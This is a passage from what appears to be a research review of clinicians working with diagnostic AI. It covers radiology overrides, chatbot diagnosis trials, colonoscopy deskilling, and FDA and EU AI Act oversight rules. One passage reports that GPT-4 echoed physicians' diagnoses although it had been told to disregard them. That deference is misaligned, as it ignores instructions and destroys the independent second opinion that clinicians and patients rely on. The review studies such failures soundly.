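To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reader who combines evidence by the rules of probability. They described each radiologist's final opinion in terms of odds:

log(odds with the AI) = *u* × (evidence from the AI) + *v* × log(odds without the AI)

The AI's evidence is the logarithm of the factor by which its prediction should multiply the odds of disease. An ideal reader would give a weight of 1 to both the AI's evidence and their own. In the best-fitting model, radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own a weight of 0.88. The researchers call this automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias.

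For example, a radiologist who thinks disease is 20% likely puts the odds at 1 to 4. If the AI provides independent evidence that should multiply those odds by nine, the correct probability is 69%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist would report about 34%.

Underweighting the AI's prediction can't alone explain why some readings got worse, because a radiologist who moves too little in the right direction still improves. The harm came from radiologists treating the prediction as independent evidence when it was based on the same image they had read. Suppose 10% of patients have an abnormality, the radiologist thinks it 60% likely in this patient, and the AI gives 30%. Because 30% is above the usual rate, it looks like evidence for an abnormality, and the estimated weights would raise the radiologist's figure to about 67%. But a lower probability based on the same image should normally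 make the radiologist less sure.

Ignoring the overlap pulled the radiologist in the wrong direction in 22.5% of readings, and the AI increased the average error in those readings. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows mathematically that informative AI advice can worsen decisions when people misjudge this overlap. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found automation neglect in an experiment where the AI gave its advice in words instead of probabilities.

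A radiologist can give an AI too little weight on average and still follow it too far when it is wrong, so these findings need not contradict the mammography experiments, in which radiologists often followed wrong suggestions. The form of the advice may also matter, since the radiologists who gave the AI too little weight saw a probability instead of a suggested BI-RADS category.

### Overrides in hospital practice

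Radiologists overrule AI in clinical practice too. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studies an American hospital system that introduced AI to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. More than 30% of untreated patients die. The AI moves suspicious scans to the top of the queue and highlights the suspected clot.

Radiologists agreed with 97% of the AI's negative results and 84% of its positive ones. They rejected 30% of positive results in the first year and 12% in the second. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or begun checking its results less carefully. Some radiologists still rejected half of its positive results after years of use, while others accepted nearly all.

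These rates don't show how many overrides were mistakes. A review of similar tools found an average sensitivity of 88% and specificity of 86%. If this AI were no better and 15% of scans showed a clot (a hypothetical figure), nearly half of its positive results would be false, and radiologists who rejected only 16% of them would have rejected too few. If the AI were much more accurate, many of those rejections would have been wrong.

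Follow-up scans don't settle the matter either. When radiologists had diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no clot on 54% of the later scans. Some of the first diagnoses may have been wrong, but treatment could also have dissolved the clot. Only 3.8% of patients had another scan within 30 days, and those patients were probably not typical.

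### Physicians and chatbots on written cases

Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether their findings apply to generative AI such as chatbots. A chatbot discusses a whole case instead of giving a probability for one abnormality, so a physician can question its reasoning.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), an early trial, found that giving physicians access to a chatbot made little difference. In late 2023, the researchers gave 50 physicians up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their ordinary reference sources. The researchers also tested GPT-4 alone on the same cases.

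About a year later, Everett, Bunning and colleagues used the same cases and scoring in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. They instructed GPT-4 to compare its analysis with the physician's, list where they disagreed and criticise each diagnosis. One group of physicians saw the AI's opinion before answering, while the other answered first and could then revise their answers.

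| Trial | Physicians without AI | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (median scores) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first (average scores) | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues, physician first (average scores) | 75% | 82% | 87% |

In the earlier trial, GPT-4 alone scored 18 points higher than physicians working without it, but physicians who used it gained almost none of that lead. They may have asked it poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but Sánchez points out that the trial tested neither explanation. The comparison also favoured the AI alone because the researchers had carefully developed its instructions. Fourteen of the 50 physicians had used a language model at most once before.

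The later trial suggests that much of this gap was avoidable. Both groups of physicians who used the AI did significantly better than physicians without it, and neither group differed significantly from the AI alone. Everett and colleagues credit the new instructions, although their physicians also had more experience with chatbots. Some of the gain in the group that answered first may have come from looking at the case a second time.

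Results on the final diagnosis and next steps were 8.9 percentage points better when the AI went first. Physicians may copy the AI, but the AI also tended to copy the physician when the physician went first. In a sample of cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first. This happened even though the AI had been instructed to disregard the physician's answers. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should therefore withhold the physician's answer from the AI until the AI has given its own.

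Among the physicians who answered before consulting the AI, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted it and fell in 12. In those 12 cases, about 8% of the total, a physician replaced a better answer with a worse one.

*When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, describes another trial, in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI could consult GPT-4o on six fictitious cases. The researchers randomly assigned them to correct advice or to advice with deliberate, clinically significant errors. About 70% of the physicians consulted GPT-4o, and those exposed to the flawed advice scored significantly lower.

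According to *Trust or Verify*, the trial's registration, only some of the cases contained errors. Neither training nor the freedom to choose whether to use the chatbot was enough to protect the physicians from its errors. Both groups had access to AI advice, so the trial doesn't show how they would have done unaided.

### Letting the AI decide some cases alone

If clinicians add errors where the AI is reliable and correct them where it is not, a hospital could divide cases between the AI and clinicians. Jia and colleagues propose such a division, which they call "autonomous decision support". The AI decides some cases alone, a clinician decides others without seeing the AI's result, and the clinician uses the AI's advice on the rest. The criteria for sorting cases include the AI's confidence, the patient's history, the consequences of a mistake, and the kinds of case in which the AI or clinicians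 are known to fail.

The researchers apply the idea to COBIx, an AI that examines large-bowel biopsies, of which 30% to 40% are normal. COBIx could report a biopsy as normal by itself only if it was confident and the doctor who took the sample had seen nothing abnormal in the bowel. A pathologist would use the AI's advice to read every biopsy it classed as abnormal. A pathologist would also take over if the patient had received a transplant, because COBIx has not learned to recognise a rare complication of transplants. Two of the researchers co-founded Histofy, a diagnostic AI company, and a grant for testing COBIx partly funded the work.

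Agarwal and colleagues calculated how such a division would work for airspace opacity, a white area on the X-ray that can be fluid, pus or blood. They valued a radiologist's time at $10 per patient and varied the cost of a missed diagnosis. If a miss cost less than $100, the AI would decide almost every case. Even if a miss were extremely costly, radiologists would take part in only 51% of cases, and they would decide most of those without seeing the AI's prediction.

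Radiologists would have a much larger role if they combined the evidence correctly. With a miss valued at $10,000, the AI alone would then decide only 21% of cases. The argument for separating radiologists from the AI therefore depends on the mistakes they make when using it, which better training or a better display might reduce.

This analysis supports the part of Jia's proposal that would let the AI decide where it is confident and keep its doubtful predictions from the clinician. But Jia and colleagues also want the AI and the clinician to share the most critical decisions, while Agarwal's results suggest that sharing is seldom the best arrangement. The AI made too few confident positive predictions in the X-ray data to settle the question for those cases.

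The gain from sorting may also be modest. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) reanalysed data from 159 of the radiologists, using a program that chose the AI, the radiologist or both for each X-ray. With no penalty for using the radiologist's time, the program reduced the average error by 0.025, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with using the best single option for every X-ray. The radiologists' average error in the original experiment was about 0.22.

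In practice, sorting might also change how clinicians read. A radiologist who receives only the cases the AI has passed on will know they are doubtful. Jia and colleagues warn that clinicians who see few normal cases may come to expect disease and over-diagnose it.

### Confidence scores as a guide

Delegating cases to an AI is safe only if its confidence falls when it is likely to be wrong. The AI's confidence was a useful guide in the X-ray experiment, since the AI did better than radiologists when it was confident that an abnormality was absent and worse when it was uncertain. But the experiment tested only one AI, on patients from one health system.

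Jia and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks, the type of program behind most of these tools, are often overconfident, and that researchers disagree on how best to measure their confidence. If a new scanner caused the AI to give a wrong answer with high confidence, the sorting would send that answer straight to the patient. The COBIx plan's comparison with what the doctor saw in the bowel may therefore be a better safeguard than a stricter confidence threshold. The comparison uses information that the AI did not have, so a fault in the AI is less likely to affect both the AI's answer and the check on it.

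Even a perfectly calibrated score would leave some errors. If an AI cleared 10,000 biopsies, each with a true 99% chance of being normal, about 100 would be abnormal. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many of the 100 are cancers.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that hiding uncertain AI results reduced the harm from automation bias but increased false negatives. Clinicians may take a missing result as reassurance, as mammography readers seem to do when the AI leaves a tumour unmarked. A hospital could reduce that risk by telling clinicians when the AI has withheld a result because it was uncertain.

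### What a written case leaves out

The X-ray experiment used real images, but the chatbot trials used case summaries that clinicians had already prepared. In practice, a physician must first question and examine the patient and decide which findings to include, and an AI that receives an incomplete history may reach the wrong diagnosis however well it reasons. Partly for this reason, Goh and colleagues warn against taking their result as support for autonomous diagnosis.

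The summaries may also suit chatbots, which have learned from many similar texts. Goh and colleagues used cases that had never been public, so GPT-4 could not have memorised them, but its training could still have included texts in the same format. They also left out very simple cases and extremely rare diseases. Clinicians see both, so scores on these six cases don't show how accurate the chatbot or the physicians would be in practice.

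A physician can catch a chatbot's factual mistakes even when the case summary is complete. In Everett's trial, the AI stated that a patient had a fever when the recorded temperature was 99.6°F, below the usual American cut-off of 100.4°F. A physician noticed the mistake, and the AI accepted the correction.

Researchers have begun to test AI in more realistic settings. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 study, had an AI make suggestions aloud while physicians were still questioning a simulated patient. This tests whether physicians can use advice while they are forming their own opinion, but because the patients were simulated, the study can't determine whether a wrong diagnosis would have caused harm.

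### Could clinicians prevent the worst errors?

Even if a clinician's check lowers average accuracy, it might prevent the worst mistakes. Suppose an AI alone makes 50 errors in 1,000 patients, five of them life-threatening, while clinicians using it make 80 errors, one of them life-threatening. Many patients would prefer the clinicians despite the extra errors. Clinicians may notice that a patient looks far too ill for the AI's diagnosis, and they may check more carefully when a mistake would be dangerous.

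The chatbot scores are not a test of this argument, because only two of the 19 points were for the final diagnosis. Fifteen were for listing possible diagnoses and the evidence for and against them, which a chatbot does fluently. An answer with the wrong final diagnosis could still score 89%, more than the AI's average in Everett's trial.

The trials also included too few cases to find rare errors. Everett's figure for the AI alone comes from 30 answers to six cases. Even if those answers had concerned 30 different patients and none had contained a dangerous error, the true rate of such errors could still have been as high as about 10%.

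The limited evidence doesn't clearly favour the clinician. The planted errors in the GPT-4o trial lowered physicians' scores even though the errors were clinically significant. In Everett's trial, the AI mainly helped physicians avoid their worst answers. On the cases in that trial, at least, physicians working without AI gave more very poor answers than the AI alone.

A convincing study would record the AI's result and the clinician's final decision for each real patient, without selecting interesting cases. Experts who did not know whether an error came from the AI or the clinician would grade the harm it could cause, on a scale fixed in advance, and the researchers would follow the patients to find missed disease. Everett and colleagues also call for studies that estimate how often AI makes clinicians' decisions worse and how severe the consequences are.

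A study would have to be large to show whether a clinician's check reduces life-threatening errors. If the AI made such an error in one patient in 500 and clinicians corrected half of these without adding any, researchers would need about 8,000 patients for a good chance of detecting the benefit. They would need more if clinicians also introduced life-threatening errors.

Hospitals that use assistive AI may already have much of the data needed to test whether overruling the AI protects patients. The lung-clot study includes almost 36,000 patients whose first scan the AI had analysed, and it records the radiologists' diagnoses and which patients later died. Patients there seem to be assigned to radiologists largely by chance, and Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to use this to study the AI's effect on patients' health. They could also compare radiologists who often overrule the AI with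 those who rarely do. If patients of the first group had fewer deaths and serious complications, that would be good evidence that the overrides protect patients, provided the two groups of radiologists were otherwise equally skilled.

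## Colonoscopy in Poland: clinicians' own detection after routine AI use

Clinicians can correct an AI's misses only if they can still find disease without its help. Automation bias acts within a single reading while the AI is on, but long use of AI might also make clinicians worse at reading when it is off. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, defines this deskilling as the atrophy through disuse of a skill that someone once had. Deskilling would weaken the clinician's check even if the AI stayed the same. The most discussed evidence for it comes from colonoscopy.

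### Boxes on a live video

In a colonoscopy, a doctor (the endoscopist) passes a flexible tube with a camera through the large bowel to look for polyps, which are growths on its lining. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, so the endoscopist removes them. A single colonoscopy misses about 26% of adenomas (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*). Some never come into view. Others appear on the screen, but the endoscopist doesn't recognise them.

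AI can help with the second kind. It analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp, and the endoscopist decides whether to remove it. The endoscopist sees everything the AI analyses, but often only for a few seconds. If the AI doesn't flag an adenoma and the endoscopist doesn't notice it, the patient gets a normal result and may not have another colonoscopy for years.

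The usual measure of an endoscopist's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

### Detection without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such an AI in November and December 2021. As part of a randomised trial, the AI then switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the same endoscopists worked both with and without it. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction,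 when the endoscopists were still getting used to the AI.

Before they began using AI, the endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 endoscopists were experienced, with an average of nearly 28 years in practice and more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

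On the days with AI, the detection rate was 25.3%. AI seemed to help compared with the days without it, but the rate was still lower than before AI was introduced, a difference that could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that a decline in endoscopists' unaided detection could explain part of the benefit seen in randomised trials, where AI raised detection by an average of 8.1 percentage points in one meta-analysis. If using AI makes endoscopists less careful when they work without it, the comparison group does worse and AI looks more effective than it is.

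### Did the AI cause the fall?

Poland also suspended its bowel cancer screening programme during the study, on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free appointments for patients on their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, says the heavier workload could have lowered detection by making the endoscopists tired or rushed. But many of the added colonoscopies presumably replaced screening ones, so the endoscopists' total workload may have risen much less.

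The change in patients seems a more serious problem. Detection fell both with and without AI, as it would have if patients from the waiting list had fewer adenomas. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after the AI's introduction. Age alone could explain little of the fall. The endoscopists found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and 15% of younger ones, so if five in every 100 patients had been under 60 instead of over, the rate would have dropped by only about one percentage point. But the researchers could not adjust for differences they had not recorded, and they did not know why more than a third of the patients were having a colonoscopy.

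The average number of adenomas found in patients who had at least one stayed at 1.9, which fits a change in patients slightly better than a loss of skill. If endoscopists were overlooking more adenomas of every kind, they should also have found fewer in each of these patients. However, the study was too small to rule out a modest drop.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises another published objection, that the study's other measures did not fall significantly. This objection is weak for the total number of adenomas, which fell from 0.54 to 0.43 per colonoscopy, about the same proportion as the detection rate, and only narrowly missed significance. But the number of advanced adenomas, which are larger or otherwise more likely to become cancer, held steady at 0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy. The endoscopists may therefore have missed mostly small adenomas, which would do patients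 less harm.

Osmani also doubts that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suggest that endoscopists who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. In an earlier experiment that they cite, endoscopists' eyes moved less across the screen when the AI was on. The Polish study has no data on how long the endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, which might have shown whether they had become less thorough.

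In their reply to three letters about the study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call their work hypothesis-generating and ask for trials to test whether the effect is real. That seems right, because the study is a good reason to run such a trial but can't show how much AI use reduced clinicians' own detection, if at all.

### Norway and Japan found no loss

The best test so far is a Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). In it, 13 endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in total, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

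| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced endoscopists, the confidence interval runs from 24% lower odds of finding a polyp to 12% higher, so a drop as large as the Polish estimate of 31% is unlikely. The inexperienced group's result is less certain because three of its seven members did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

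Both studies could be right. The Norwegian endoscopists had stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish ones switched between days with and without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once the AI is gone. The Norwegian measure also excluded polyps under 5 millimetres, so it would not have shown a loss limited to those polyps.

A Japanese study is closer to the Polish one in design. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed for three years a centre that had AI in half of its endoscopy rooms, and compared 2,356 colonoscopies with AI to the same number without. Detection without AI did not decline. But endoscopists may improve with practice over three years, and Pedersen and colleagues point out that this could hide a loss.

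Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed a more worrying result in the Japanese data, where endoscopists found 31 invasive cancers without AI and only 16 with it. They suggest that the boxes may distract endoscopists with trivial polyps. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura and colleagues answer that the cancers averaged two centimetres across and that the patients in the two groups probably differed in ways the study had not measured. Neither explanation has been ruled out. If the boxes do distract endoscopists, the harm would occur while the AI is on, so it would not be deskilling.

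### Trainees who have always had AI

Experienced endoscopists learned to find polyps before AI existed, but a trainee who has always had AI to mark them with boxes may never acquire the skill. Jason Dominitz, who led a study of AI in American veterans' hospitals, asks in *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* (GI & Hepatology News) whether trainees will learn "to look for green boxes rather than to look for polyps". In his study, adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at hospitals that received AI and fell slightly at the others. The veterans' health service has since decided to buy AI for all its hospitals, so future trainees there may seldom work without it.

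Orzeszko and colleagues found the opposite of what Dominitz fears. They compared three endoscopists who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it, using the first 1,000 colonoscopies each did unaided after training. The AI-trained endoscopists found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others, and spent about a minute longer inspecting the bowel. The researchers think having to check the AI's many false alarms taught the AI-trained group to look more carefully.

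The comparison is between two groups of only three endoscopists each. The five-point gap between them could easily have nothing to do with how they trained, since detection before AI ranged from 21.7% to 39.7% across the four Polish centres. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a meta-analysis of five randomised trials, found that AI helps trainees while they use it. It identifies their later performance without AI as the priority for research.

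There is even less evidence from other kinds of diagnosis. Sánchez searched for studies of skill loss among clinicians who use AI and found direct evidence in only one, the Polish study. Some experiments suggest that AI can teach. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes a trial in which 12 trainee radiologists learned to classify breast ultrasound images. Those who learned with software scored 52 on average, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. Results for medical students are mixed. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education*, students who practised with AI on 100 cases got better at spotting hip fractures, but students who practised on 15 chest X-rays did no better than a control group. These were short courses designed to teach, unlike years of routine work with an AI that points out the answer.

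An experiment in school mathematics shows why the difference may matter. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that pupils with unrestricted access to a chatbot did better than pupils who never had it while practising, but worse once it was taken away. A tutoring version that gave structured support largely avoided this harm.

### How a loss of skill weakens the check

Suppose that the whole fall in detection in Poland was due to lost skill, and that 400 of every 1,000 patients have an adenoma (an invented figure). The endoscopists, working without AI, would have found adenomas in 284 of the 400 before the fall and 224 after it. Suppose also that they accept every correct AI mark, and that they find adenomas the AI has missed as often as any others. In the earlier notation, *m* rises from 0.29 to 0.44.

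| Patients whose adenomas go undetected, of 400 | Before the fall | After the fall |
|---|---|---|
| AI marks adenomas in 80% of them | 23 | 35 |
| AI marks adenomas in 60% of them | 46 | 70 |
| AI is off | 116 | 176 |

The number of missed patients rises by about half in every row, although the AI is no worse than before. With the better AI, the overall detection rate falls only from 37.7% to 36.5%, which a hospital would probably not notice. The endoscopists' loss of skill leads to 12 more missed patients per 1,000 while the AI works well, 24 more if it gets worse, and 60 more if it breaks down. A hospital that measures only how its endoscopists do with AI may therefore not discover this loss until the AI gets worse or breaks down, when it most needs their skill.

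The table probably overstates how much the clinician's check helps. The Polish endoscopists' actual detection rate with AI was only 25.3%, which suggests that they missed many of the same adenomas as the AI or dismissed its correct marks.

### Sessions without AI

The most common proposal is regular practice with the AI off. In one of the published letters, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend doing this during routine work or in simulation, and keeping separate records of performance with and without AI. They don't regard every loss of unaided skill as harmful, because an endoscopist who spends less effort on spotting polyps may spend more on exposing the whole lining of the bowel, which the AI can't do. They consider this shift in effort unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong.

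In another of the letters, Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend sessions without AI for trainees, and teaching about serrated polyps, which are often flat and hard to see. In the veterans' study, AI did not help endoscopists find more of these polyps. Budzyń and colleagues suggest cognitive forcing, which makes doctors think a case through themselves before they rely on the AI.

None of the colonoscopy studies compared endoscopists who had regular sessions without AI with endoscopists who had none. The Polish study offers an indirect test, because the endoscopists did 47% of their colonoscopies in the second period without AI. If the AI caused the fall in detection, doing that many colonoscopies unaided did not prevent it. The Japanese endoscopists also did about half of theirs without AI, but their detection did not fall. Turning the AI off may not be enough if endoscopists treat unaided sessions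 as an interruption rather than as practice.

Separate records would help, but they would take time to build up. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in one endoscopist's detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need about 800 unaided colonoscopies from before the fall and 800 from after. Ten endoscopists could supply that many with 80 each in both periods, but the pooled figure would not show which of them had got worse. Hospitals could also test endoscopists once a year on recorded videos with known polyps. Everyone would see the same patients, which would remove the main weakness of the Polish study, although people may search harder in a test than in routine work.

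## Who answers for an error the clinician did not catch

Long use of AI may weaken clinicians' ability to check it, and some clinicians never had the skill. American and European law still rely on that check. In the United States, software can be exempt from regulation as a medical device if clinicians are able to check its output. In the European Union, makers of high-risk AI will have to make such a check possible. Neither rule requires anyone to measure how many of the AI's errors clinicians catch.

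### Software that American law leaves unregulated

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from device regulation. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document, explains the four conditions that such software must meet:

- It does not analyse a medical image, a signal such as an ECG, or a pattern of repeated measurements.
- It works from medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results or published guidelines.
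- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing that person's judgement.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software.

The last condition makes the clinician's check a reason not to regulate the software, but it depends on what the maker intends the software to let clinicians do, not on what they actually do. The FDA recommends that makers explain what data the software uses, how they developed and tested it, and what information is missing for a particular patient. It adds that some makers may need to test whether users can understand these explanations. A maker could do all of this without finding out how often doctors notice a wrong recommendation.

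Some software still fails the condition. One of the FDA's examples is software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using the patient's record and the radiologist's report. The maker trained it on 100,000 cases, and the decision isn't urgent. The FDA would regulate it anyway, because the maker doesn't adequately disclose which information the software uses, whether the test data were independent of the training data, or what most influenced a recommendation.

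Software that analyses images or signals can't qualify for exemption from FDA regulation, however easily a clinician could check it. The FDA regulates programs that mark abnormalities on an image, for example, and programs that detect atrial fibrillation on an ECG. Software that analyses even five successive gaps between heartbeats from a long recording is regulated too, because the FDA counts them as a pattern. The guidance justifies this only by citing the wording of the law and the agency's many years of regulating such products.

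Another plausible reason is that a doctor can trace a guideline-based recommendation back to a rule and the patient's data, but can't trace a neural network's score back through the pixels. A radiologist who looks at the same mammogram provides a useful second reading but doesn't review how the software reached its result.

A finding written in a report counts as medical information, and the exemption can cover software that uses it. For example, the FDA says software meets the third condition if it takes a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation from a report on a long heart recording and ranks the treatments. Some false diagnoses persist in patients' records, and if this is one of them, a doctor could check the ranking against the guidelines, find nothing wrong and prescribe an anticoagulant to a patient who doesn't need it.

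### What changed in January 2026

The FDA issued the new guidance on 6 January and replaced it with a slightly corrected version on 29 January. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Cooley, notes that the guidance changes how the FDA interprets the law, but the law itself is the same.

One change concerns software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list. The law firm Hooper Lundy explains that the FDA will not enforce the device rules for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The FDA's examples include software that recommends a specific antibiotic and software that gives one diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable.

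Letting software show only one option seems risky, because Novotny's ECG experiment gives some reason to think that doctors are more likely to accept a wrong answer when it appears alone than when it appears in a list. The FDA's condition also gives the least protection when the software is wrong. If the software recommends the wrong antibiotic, another option was appropriate, but the doctor sees only the recommended one.

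The other change, according to the National Law Review, is that the FDA removed most of the language under which software for urgent decisions automatically failed the third condition, and now considers urgency under the fourth. Such software will often still fail, because the FDA says that a professional making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation, and that automation bias increases under time pressure. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease may therefore escape enforcement, while software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours does not.

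McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) concludes that more products can now reach the market without FDA review. The change mostly affects software that works from text and test results, such as the chatbots in the written-case trials if a maker sold one for that purpose. ECG, mammography and EEG software is still regulated as a medical device.

Device regulation doesn't guarantee that anyone can check the result either. With clearance K223504, the FDA allowed a seizure monitor to diagnose status epilepticus in settings where nobody present may be able to read the EEG. The evidence that the software works then has to replace the doctor's review, so it needs to be much stronger than for software whose results a doctor can easily check.

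### Europe's oversight duty

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI, a category that includes most AI medical devices, to design systems that people can oversee effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*). The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override that output and stop the system. The maker must also enable the overseer to "remain aware" of automation bias.

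The article doesn't require a clinician to check every result. Oversight has to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, so monitoring might be enough for an autonomous tool such as Vara's certified mammography AI. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, the Act normally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. It has no such rule for a cancer diagnosis, although many breast screening programmes use two readers by choice.

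In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) say they believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They criticise it for requiring only awareness of automation bias, and for placing that duty on the maker. The bias also depends on people's motivation and on how their work is organised, which the hospital controls. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

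Awareness alone is probably a weak remedy, since a course on AI did not protect physicians from wrong advice in the GPT-4o trial. The European Parliament had earlier called for safety by design as well as training. It warned that people might trust AI more than their own judgement and miss chances to refine their skills, a concern the Polish colonoscopy study also raised. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, the final Act's explanatory recitals no longer contain an explicit warning about this.

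The duty will also be hard to enforce. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that automation bias is difficult to prove in a particular case, partly because the correct decision is often unknown. Even if a woman's later cancer shows that her mammogram was misread, an inspector can't know whether the same radiologist would have found the tumour without AI. Experiments can't explain one reader's mistake, because they measure the average effect on a group of readers. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) likewise describes defining effective oversight as an unsolved problem.

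These rules don't yet apply to medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them by a year for AI in regulated products, to 2 August 2028. The law firm Gleiss Lutz reports that the European Commission had proposed to exempt medical devices from most of the Act, but the Parliament and the member states kept them in. Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance* confirms that the 2028 date covers most AI medical devices.

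Even then, the rules won't apply to a system already on the market unless its design changes significantly. The exemption covers new units of a model as well as those already sold. A private clinic could buy a mammography tool in 2031 that is exempt from Article 14, as long as the maker first sold that model before August 2028 and had not significantly changed its design. Makers update AI often, so many tools may lose the exemption sooner. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, and this deadline would apply to systems for public hospitals if they count as public authorities.

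The rules could change again before they take effect. *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, on the Romanian news site caleaeuropeana.ro, reports that the Parliament's health committee wants to remove requirements duplicated across the AI Act and the medical device rules. The committee, whose position is not law, also wants medical institutions to have rules on human supervision of high-risk devices.

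### The thyroid nodule

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, The BMJ, 2026) argues that relying on a clinician's check shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. In its opening example, an endocrinologist examines a patient's thyroid with ultrasound and thinks a nodule is a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious.

| | Nodule is harmless | Nodule is cancer |
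|---|---|---|
| Doctor accepts the flag | Patient has needless and possibly harmful care | Patient gets a timely diagnosis |
| Doctor overrides the flag | Patient avoids a biopsy | Patient gets a late diagnosis, and the doctor may be liable |

Overriding the AI takes more work even when the doctor is right, because the doctor has to reassure the patient and document why there was no biopsy. Toro-Tobon and colleagues say this arrangement assumes that doctors already at the limits of their time and attention can reliably correct the errors of complex software while caring for patients. It makes doctors the final guarantors of a product they didn't design.

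Liability can also lead a doctor to decide against the patient's interest. Suppose a delayed cancer diagnosis is 20 times as harmful as a needless biopsy (the figures here are invented). The patient is then better off without a biopsy if the chance of cancer is below 1 in 21, or about 5%. But a patient is unlikely to sue over a biopsy that the AI supported, and quite likely to sue over a cancer that the AI found and the doctor dismissed. A doctor who therefore treats the delay as 200 times as bad as the biopsy will override the AI's recommendation to biopsy only when the chance of cancer is below 0.5%. Patients whose chance is between 0.5% and 5% will have biopsies that protect the doctor but that they would be better off without.

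This pressure raises *a*, the share of false flags that clinicians accept, and lowers *d*, the share of correct flags that they dismiss. Fear of liability could therefore prevent some missed cancers but lead to more needless biopsies. It would be less help in catching cancers that the AI missed, because a clinician who also misses one can point out that the AI found nothing.

*Who's really in the loop?*, a paper in The Lancet, argues more broadly that the human check is more symbolic than protective, and that current governance makes individuals responsible while obscuring the role of institutions. One reason it gives is that a single reviewer can't detect some harms to particular groups. If an AI misses more disease in Black women, for instance, a radiologist who reads a few of their scans each week is unlikely to see the pattern. Only the hospital or the AI's maker has enough data to find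 it.

### The case for holding the doctor responsible

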